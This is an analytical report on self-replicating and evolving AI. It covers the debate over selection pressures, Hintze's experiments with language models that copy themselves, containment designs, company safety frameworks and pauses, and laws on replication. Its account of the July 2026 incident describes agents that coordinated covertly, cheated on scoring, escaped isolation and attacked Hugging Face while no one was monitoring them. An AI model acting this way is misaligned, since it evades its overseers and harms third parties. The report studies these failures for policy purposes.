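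Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning that includes breeding to show that selection applies to AI, then relies on a narrower one, blind selection with nobody choosing, to predict selfishness. This criticism succeeds against his argument as he states it. The premise about selfish agents needs separate evidence of what firms and their customers select for.

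Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the comparison with dogs doesn't establish that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed its systems to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that selection over many generations could produce AI systems that resist being switched off if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed for money and computing time.

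An intelligent system might also behave well only while people were deciding whether to keep it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need a selfish motive to pretend in this way, and selfishness is what the objection is supposed to explain. This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate scheming, but selection can favour a hidden fault without any motive. If a safety test catches most bad variants, the ones it misses will survive. Boudry accepts that evolution can produce deception without intention, but says that deception in current models is mostly imitated from their training text, and that companies retrain models when they find it.

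In July 2026 PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry's comment on the warning, alongside *Reply to Boudry*. In the reply, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quote his central objection, that they "overstated" how close the danger is. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. In his longer essay he supports a ban on AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild, and thinks some will probably get loose eventually.

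In their reply, Müller and colleagues first cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then go further and say that governments must prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The Rio wording doesn't require this, and their version ignores the cost of the measures. They also appeal to an "intuition" they share with Hendrycks, which does little to answer a critic who disputes that judgement.

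Their argument about testing is stronger. A breeder judges an AI system by its behaviour, because nobody fully understands how it works inside. But tests may not reveal a rare failure. Suppose an agent fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks will miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time. If the owner then runs a million copies that each do one task a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

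Müller and colleagues cite the Fudan and Palisade tests of AI replication to show that the danger is close. They concede that those systems didn't acquire their abilities by evolving, but say that such abilities could make an ecosystem scenario possible. The tests support that limited claim but don't show when such a scenario might occur.

The two sides also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI, referring to the city where the first known outbreak occurred. Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI from the beginning. The reply concedes this difference but says the similarity is that scientists already knew the routes a new disease could take to reach people, and stricter regulation could have restricted those routes.

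### Is a profit-seeking owner a careful breeder?

A careful breeder knows which traits they want, can see whether an animal has them, and decides which animals reproduce. A company may do each of these things less well with self-replicating systems that can evolve.

A company selects for whatever traits raise its profit. These often include obedience and reliability, since customers won't pay for an agent that ignores them. But Hendrycks observes that appearing useful can help a product spread as much as being useful. In a hypothetical case, two versions of an agent start with equal numbers of customers. One keeps 95 per cent of its customers each month because it hides its mistakes better, while the other keeps 90 per cent. After two years, the first version has 79 per cent of the remaining customers. If the company then bases its next model on the more popular version, it has unintentionally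 selected for hiding mistakes.

The firm also sees only some of the consequences. It can measure sales, running costs, test scores and complaints, but these don't show harm to strangers unless somebody traces it back to the agent. Even with better information, a firm that doesn't pay for the harm could knowingly choose the more harmful of two variants.

Customers' choices are harder to interpret. Boudry, Müller and colleagues think that when many users can copy and modify a model, the result is more like an ecosystem than a farm. A firm may select for obedience, but online platforms then select for whatever keeps people's attention, and criminals select for skill at attack. Rana and Singh also include engagement and market performance among the pressures that could drive evolution.

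Boudry calls this breeding by many people, as when thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan and often without realising it. He adds that people who want different things will probably produce many kinds of AI, as they have produced many kinds of dog, so the market as a whole is unlikely to converge on selfishness. If a platform ends up with an addictive product, he blames its pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes, rather than blind evolution. He is right about who is responsible, but a regulator would still have to deal with the product.

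Biologists don't agree on what counts as domesticated, even for animals. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the usual assumption that domestic species are those under human control. They say that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Calling an AI system domesticated therefore doesn't show that anyone controls it.

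A more practical test is whether anybody can refuse to copy a variant that is spreading well. A company that rents out an agent can refuse, because it runs the servers and decides which version to offer. Customers influence that decision but don't make it, so the company is still breeding the agent, even if it does so badly.

Each user of an open-weight model can refuse to use a variant but can't stop others from copying it. Customers lose even that choice when agents pay for their own offspring, as Automaton's are supposed to, because buying a service from one agent may fund a new agent that the customer has never heard of. Although people make every purchase in such a market, it fits the ecosystem scenario because no person decides which variants reproduce. An owner who designs a product this way gives up the role of breeder but still profits from the population.

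### An experiment with evolving language models

In November 2026 Arend Hintze, who works on artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, reported the most direct test so far of whether language models can evolve. *Self-Replicating Language Models* follows von Neumann's scheme, with a text called the genome in place of the tape. Each model writes out its genome, which is then run as a program that builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text. Mistakes in the writing are mutations. A sealed software environment runs the programs and supplies the computing power, but never edits a genome.

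The simplest version copied itself well, but every mutation was fatal because it broke the program. Hintze then deliberately built a poor copier whose settings could change without breaking the program. A population of 100 competed, each with a fixed allowance of computation. Each model used part of it for its own training and the rest for offspring, so accurate copiers that needed little computation left the most descendants. Over 16 generations the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations, to the settings for the network's size and learning speed, produced nearly all of this improvement.

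Selecting parents by the wrong measure can wipe out a population. In an earlier run, Hintze selected them only for how few resources they took to build. A mutant that barely trained won 99 of the 100 places as a parent in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

Traits that nobody selected for tended to decay. One lineage carried 100 facts that made no difference to its success, and after 300 steps mutations had altered 26 of them. Another lineage had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It did so perfectly by step 107, but meanwhile one mutation doubled the computation needed for each copy, and another damaged the part of the program that produced useful variation. A safety rule could decay in the same way if an owner built it into the first copies and then selected only for sales.

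In a different design, the models passed on their weights directly, with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. On average, the models that could still reproduce improved at the block-catching task only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them.

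Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a change had turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. Their offspring were then exact copies without fatal mutations, so they replaced their competitors. Living organisms can reduce their mutation rate, but not to zero. Because a language model can stop mutating entirely, Hintze suggests that evolution in such systems may limit itself.

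This result may not apply to a population under attack, because nothing in the experiment tried to find and delete the copies. If defenders kept changing their methods, a population that had stopped mutating might die out while a more variable one adapted. Exact copying also isn't guaranteed to appear in time. When Hintze prevented identical copies from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out, but he imposed that rule from the start.

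The experiment used models with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, far smaller than those in commercial agents. Hintze also had a real language model with 600 million parameters train a new model from its own output. The new model learned to reproduce the genome well, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Training it took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. Producing a population of 100 better copies would take four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

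A large model might be able to evolve with fewer resources by copying its weights exactly, then training the copy a little further on a collection of text that it also passes on and changes. Hintze describes this but didn't test it. He thinks the nearer danger is a tiny model that evolves to exploit one security weakness.

A population that has stopped mutating can still spread if its R is above 1, but a reliable way to detect one copy will work on all of them. A software firm could require exact copying, as Moore did for his artificial plants. The firm would give up any improvements that evolution might have brought, and the requirement wouldn't bind anyone else who could edit the program.

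## Can firms control replicating systems without regulation?

Exact copying is one of several safeguards that a firm could build into a replicating system before any government asks for it. Such designs are the best argument for self-regulation, because a system that can't copy itself outside its owner's premises stays contained even if the owner later becomes careless. The argument is weaker when containment depends on what the owner's staff do every day, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

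### Systems that stop when the supply stops

In the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle describe, a transmitter sends instructions to all the replicating units, which then carry them out. The units store no instructions of their own, unlike wheat, which has them in every cell, so a unit that strays out of range can't build a copy. The firm distributes the machinery that builds copies, which von Neumann called the constructor, and keeps the instructions, which he called the tape.

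The protein-making machinery in a living cell works this way. It receives instructions from the nucleus as messenger molecules, and production stops if the messages stop. Researchers who blocked one type of messenger cut output of the protein it encodes by 98 per cent.

A firm can also control replication by making each unit depend on a part or chemical that only the firm supplies, which Freitas and Merkle call a vitamin architecture. This fails if the units can get the part or chemical from their surroundings. Oxitec's mosquitoes depend on tetracycline, so the EPA kept them away from likely sources of it.

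Both designs stop a machine when it no longer receives a signal. BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, similarly requires each robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within a second of losing the operator's signal. An off switch that needs a signal, by contrast, fails if the signal doesn't arrive.

Freitas and Merkle prefer a single source of control for safety, though they accept that local control is sturdier and more adaptable. A single transmitter is also an obvious target, since anyone who seized it could direct every unit.

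Firms can build a limit on reproduction into the replicator itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a tobacco plant with one gene that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. The plant can reproduce by self-pollination, but if it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds can't grow. This protects neighbouring fields and avoids the main objection to "terminator" seed, which was that it would force farmers to buy new seed every year. But seed companies have less reason to fund this design, because it doesn't protect their sales.

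### The Foresight guidelines

In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology organisation, turned ideas like these into guidelines for machines built from individual molecules. Freitas and Merkle helped draft them. The first development principle was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The drafters also wanted replicating systems to generate audit trails and stop working on a set date.

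One proposal is to encrypt each machine's instructions to prevent evolution. Even a small copying error would then make the instructions decode into nonsense, so the machine couldn't build an altered offspring that works. Encryption doesn't limit the number of exact copies.

The drafters understood that firms would need a reason to adopt these designs. They suggested cheaper insurance for developers who certified that they complied, and less access to patents, technology and markets for those who refused. In June 2000 Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, became the first corporate supporter. Its president said he was pleased that two of its senior scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had taken part in the drafting. The pledge required little of Zyvex, since nobody had such a replicator to sell, and it provides almost no evidence of how a firm would behave once the rules began to reduce its profits.

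Lewis (2009) called the fear of stray molecular replicators a red herring. He quoted Martine Rothblatt, who complained that nearly half of the guidelines dealt with self-replication, although their drafters seemed to think it unnecessary, uneconomic and therefore unlikely. Rothblatt preferred an international body with the exclusive right to produce replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added that the world would need self-replicating defences against malicious replicators. Lewis thought the behaviour of the intelligence controlling the machines mattered more than controls on their copying machinery.

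Rothblatt's complaint has a reasonable answer. A rule against something unprofitable is a small burden, and the drafters might have been wrong about the profits, since Moore thought exponential output was the whole attraction of replication. Replication also deserves extra attention because it can turn one mistake into millions. Kurzweil's point is harder to answer, because an attacker could jam the signal that a broadcast-controlled defence relies on. Lewis's point still holds. In a molecular factory, the machines that copy can be separate from the intelligence that directs them, but an AI agent is both.

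### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A hosted model comes close to a broadcast architecture, since a stray harness stops working if the company refuses its requests. The company has a commercial reason to keep hosting the model because it can charge for every use. However, hosting protects only against copies outside the company. An agent running inside the company may be much closer to the weights and the computers that could run them.

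A downloaded model contains all the information needed to copy it. It needs electricity and a suitable chip to run, but the company that owns the model doesn't control the supply of either, so it can't limit copying by withholding them. The company could add an expiry date or require a key before the model starts, but these checks would be part of the software around the weights, and whoever runs the model could remove them. Encrypting the weights doesn't solve this either, because a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the computer can then copy the decrypted version.

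A model's design can keep it under its owner's control only if the owner never publishes the weights. A firm that hopes to win users by giving its model away has a reason to publish them, and can't take them back later.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI hosted the models involved in the July 2026 incident on its own systems but still lost control of what they did. It was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into practice software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them before the incident.

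Agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, the public library of AI models. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they got it.

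OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the package store, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the store, and agents set up a new message board |
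| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI took eight days after the break-in to notice anything and nine to realise that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details involved, Hugging Face had already done so. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to obstruct it, but an article in the National Law Review notes that none alerted a researcher.

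The agents acted together without permission, but they did not replicate. OpenAI had started them, and the group grew because agents that were already running found the message board and joined.

The incident is still relevant to whether an owner could contain a replicator. To copy itself, an agent would need internet access, login details and a machine to run on. The agents at OpenAI obtained the first two, and by 19 July they also had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Their methods spread from agent to agent without anyone at the company choosing this. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store, it closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found others.

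The missed warning in May would have mattered far more than the slow response in July if the agents had been replicating. The invented population used earlier doubles every three days. At that rate, one copy would become about six in the eight days between the break-in and the alert, but about 80,000 in the roughly seven weeks between late May and the alert, if it could find enough machines. The leaders of the July outage response worked for the same company as the team that saw the early signs, but they didn't know what the message board meant or even that it existed.

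OpenAI also had tools that it didn't use. It ran monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too generous, because OpenAI had made them better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and harness from the public version of ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

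The company says it reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do. That is a fair reason to remove refusals from a test of hacking ability, but it doesn't explain the missing monitors, since reading an agent's reasoning doesn't have to change what the agent can do.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, which excluded the events in May, and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says it noted in the report any redaction that hid something important to its conclusions. But it didn't check OpenAI's account of the earlier months or of how the company responded. OpenAI's admission that staff saw signs in May is believable because it is embarrassing, but outsiders need to test the claim about the monitors because it makes the company look good.

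### Replication in company safety frameworks

AI companies have also written down what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

In their early safety frameworks, AI companies treated autonomous replication as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's first policy included tests of whether a model could replicate and survive without human help, and a high enough score would have required stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that would trigger further testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered replication under "model autonomy", but the April 2025 version moved it to a list of risks to study.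 Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a threshold for a model that could rent computers and run more copies of itself on them, but the company dropped that threshold in February 2025. All three companies kept or added a threshold for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

One argument for this change is that replication takes skill at programming and sometimes at hacking, so a company that measures those skills should get some warning. Another is that a model that can design its own successors may be more dangerous than one that can only copy itself. But one of the models that replicated in the Fudan tests was small enough to run on a personal computer and far from able to automate AI research. A framework built around the most capable models would miss the small ones that Zhou and Freeman expect to spread across household devices.

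Companies can also rewrite these documents whenever they like. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth in less than three years. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but a promise in the current edition may not appear in the next.

### The promise to pause

In its early policies, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing stronger models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. At first, the only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

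In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained the decision in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He said the company had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but this hadn't happened. He thought a company that stopped while others went ahead would lose credibility on risk. Anthropic says it will still honour the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

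Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, is that staff are under pressure to conclude that a model hasn't reached a danger threshold if reaching it forces their company to take expensive action. The same pressure would affect a company that tested its own products for replication.

Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, accepted some of this reasoning but objected to Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" make such commitments alone. He thought "will not" was more accurate, and concluded that voluntary commitments don't work. Williams and Freund were less troubled, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred a frank policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed its new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company, but pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

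A company can always stop a training run, so Hashim is right about the word. But Kaplan is also right that stopping may put the company at a disadvantage, for the reasons given earlier about rivals and restraint. Anthropic made the point again in June 2026 when it called for a system of collective pauses, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026).

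Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

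Anthropic went further in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

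These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. A company that had dropped its promise to pause still paused twice in one year. But each company chose when to stop and restart, and the pauses with a reported length lasted weeks. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a firm that delays for six weeks may lose some ground without losing the race. Nobody knows whether a firm would stay stopped while a rival overtook it.

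### Means and motive

OpenAI lacked the means to prevent some of what happened in July. It had tested the environment meant to hold the agents, but they escaped through flaws the company didn't know about. It also had no reliable way to train agents to give up on an impossible task. Stronger incentives might have led it to spend more on both problems, but even a firm that wants to find every flaw may miss some. A firm that has published a model's weights can't recall them, although it could have contained the model before then.

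By contrast, OpenAI already had the missing monitors and ran them elsewhere. Within weeks of the incident, it required monitoring for all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. It also told staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitors improved a little in those weeks, but the main change was that the company now had a strong reason to use them. The warning that went astray in May is harder to classify. It looks more like poor organisation than indifference, though a firm decides how much to spend on getting warnings to the right people.

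Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it lacked a motive to keep it. It was able to pause, since stopping requires no technology, but it said openly that it expected a pause to hurt it and benefit its rivals.

OpenAI's decision to put its largest planned training run on hold shows that a firm may have both the ability and a reason to slow down. It is weaker evidence that the firm would do so to protect strangers, because it also had to satisfy customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with staff who could detect the attack and make it public. The owner of a hijacked television probably couldn't do either, and a firm whose model spread between televisions might never receive a complaint.

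## What does existing law say about AI replication?

Hacking into someone else's device to run an AI model on it is a crime in most countries, but hacking laws don't cover copying that involves no hacking. The European Union requires the makers of the most powerful AI models to assess the risk of self-replication, and California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious accidents. None of these laws limits the number of copies or requires a company to get permission before its system makes another.

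### The European Union

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes "risks from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" in a list of dangers that deserve attention. A recital explains the purpose of a law but imposes no duty. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

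The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)* explains that this threshold is a rough proxy for the model's ability, chosen because it is clear.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out in detail how a provider can meet these duties. A firm may show that it complies with the Act in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out, but it can't opt out of the Act. Firms that sign the Code must examine four risks for every model it covers. One is loss of control, meaning that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the Code gives self-replication as a possible cause. The provider then has to:

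1. write scenarios of how people might lose control, and test the model's relevant abilities and tendencies;
2. estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
3. compare the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, leaving a margin for mistakes in the tests;
4. decide whether the risk is acceptable, and give its reasons to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on sale.

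If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must reduce it before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. It may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model, and must then repeat the assessment. Of the rules in this section, this one comes closest to limiting replication, since it could keep a model off the market if that model escapes and multiplies. But the provider defines the risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. It could conclude, perhaps correctly, that a model able to copy itself is safe enough on well-monitored servers.

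The AI Office sees the reasoning without redactions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand information, inspect a model or have it recalled, though a recall would do little about copies people have already downloaded. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code also requires providers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model moves its own weights out of secure storage. However, weights that anyone can download are not in secure storage, so an open-weight model that copies itself doesn't fit the definition.

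Another exemption has a similar effect. A provider doesn't have to follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing the worse model, but less sense for replication, since the worse model may still be able to spread.

Small models mostly fall outside these duties altogether. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about

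6 × parameters × training tokens

operations. One of the models that copied itself in the Fudan tests had 14 billion parameters. If its developer had trained it on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), that would have taken about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the EU threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but the Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match those of the most advanced models. A small model that spreads across household devices would be hard to fit into that definition, however many copies there were.

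### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, doesn't mention replication. The law, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to "frontier models", those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

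The law could cover replication that results in a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer must report a loss of control, or stolen or escaped weights, only if the result is "death or bodily injury".

Suppose a frontier model copied its weights from its developer's servers to a rented machine abroad and ran there for a month without hurting anyone. The EU Code would require the developer to report this. California would require a report only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been injured in the attack on Hugging Face either, so OpenAI's duty to report it under California's law would probably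 have depended on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception. Even then, the law excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions and the same two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A large developer also can't develop or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the firm's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The state office can ask for more information, and might use that power to ask about replication.

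The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. This fixes one weakness of voluntary safety frameworks, under which companies judge their own compliance. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's planning and disclosure rules, including the developer's own safety plan. If that plan has no test for replication, the auditor may have nothing to check on that point.

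A firm's deadline for reporting an incident matters more when the system involved can copy itself. The last column of the table below uses the hypothetical population from earlier, which doubles every three days.

| Law | Applies to models trained with more than | Time to report | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Code | 10^25 operations | 5 days (serious cyber breach) | 3.2 times |
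| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 15 days | 32 times |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 72 hours | 2 times |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 72 hours | 2 times |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 24 hours begin only when the firm finds out about the incident, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents.

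A developer that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models. In California and New York, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A firm that has never trained a frontier model has no duties under any of the three laws. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

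The penalties are small for the firms that qualify. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large developer that operates in Illinois without a disclosure statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of the smallest firm the rule covers.

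Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. For replication, that depends on what firms disclose. If a firm promised in its plan to keep R below 1 outside its own servers, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. But the law doesn't require the promise, and a firm may change its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

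### The federal government

Federal policy in autumn 2026 relied on voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's review from late October, describes two. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

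The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the promise most relevant to replication, that the companies' models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A model that broke into a server to copy itself would violate this promise if its owner hadn't intended the break-in, but the promise would still allow a product to copy itself onto rented servers if its owner had designed it to do so.

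The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no government-appointed auditor or standard method of testing, so each company can choose who audits it and, to a large extent, what the auditor looks for. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

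On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The main federal guidance on managing AI risk, from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary. The National Law Review notes that the guidance advises developers to safely stop work on systems that pose unacceptable risks.

Some politicians want binding rules. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that addresses loss of control. ITWeb reports that more than 20 state attorneys general have also asked Congress to regulate large models. A federal law could override state laws such as SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

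### China

Since 1994, a Chinese regulation on computer security has defined a computer virus as code that can replicate itself and that also damages a computer's functions or data, or interferes with its use. Chinese criminal law punishes people who deliberately make or spread destructive programs if the consequences are serious. A worm would meet the definition of a virus, but an AI agent that copied itself onto rented machines without causing damage or interference would not.

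China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists self-replication among the ways future AI systems might escape human control. It is official but nonbinding guidance, so it does not prohibit replication.

### Laws written for other purposes

General laws on computer crime and compensation apply to small firms as well as large ones. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer intentionally without authorisation and cause damage. A jury convicted Robert Morris under this law for releasing the Internet worm. An appeals court ruled in 1991 that his lack of intent to cause damage was no defence, because prosecutors only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access. Congress has since rewritten the offence to distinguish between deliberate, reckless and other damage.

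Laws against hacking are harder to apply when an AI agent decides on its own to break in, because the agent can't stand trial and prosecutors must show that a person had the required intent. If a firm tells its agent to copy itself onto any machine it can get into, the firm's intent is fairly clear. The firm has a better defence if the agent was supposed to rent its servers and started hacking on its own.

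California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026 while investigating incidents that involved its models. ITWeb quotes him as saying that developers who fail to stop their models from carrying out cyber attacks, even during testing, "can and should be held legally accountable". This is a prosecutor's opinion, and courts may disagree.

Victims can also sue for negligence, but they have to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. The National Law Review compares AI agents with trading algorithms, since a financial firm can't escape liability by blaming its software. But financial regulators have spent decades telling firms how to supervise automated trading, whereas nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a self-replicating product. Courts also often refuse to compensate people who had no prior relationship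 with the firm for purely financial losses.

The new state laws may help victims indirectly. SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to a California State Senate press release, and New York and Illinois don't let victims sue under their acts. But the New York law leaves other legal claims intact. If a developer publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, a victim who sues for negligence can use the plan as evidence.

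Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence, because the victim has to show that a product was defective but not that the maker was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider whether a product can keep learning after it is sold, which could matter for copies that change. The directive covers personal injury and damage to private property or data, but not a business's lost profits. American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

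### A start-up whose agent pays for its own copies

A hypothetical start-up in California has 12 employees and rents out a bookkeeping agent to small businesses in the United States and Europe. The agent runs an open-weight model that another company trained. It rents a server with money from its own wallet, and the start-up takes a fee from customers' payments. As in the earlier invented example, the agent receives $12 a day and saves enough in 30 days to pay for a copy on another rented server. Nobody at the start-up approves the copies. If every agent finds enough customers to copy itself every 30 days, there will be 4,096 agents after 360 days.

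The three state laws don't apply to the start-up, because it has never trained a frontier model. They still wouldn't apply if the population kept growing, because none of them uses the number of copies as a threshold. Total income would pass $500 million a year at about 114,000 agents, but revenue counts only if the firm is already a frontier developer.

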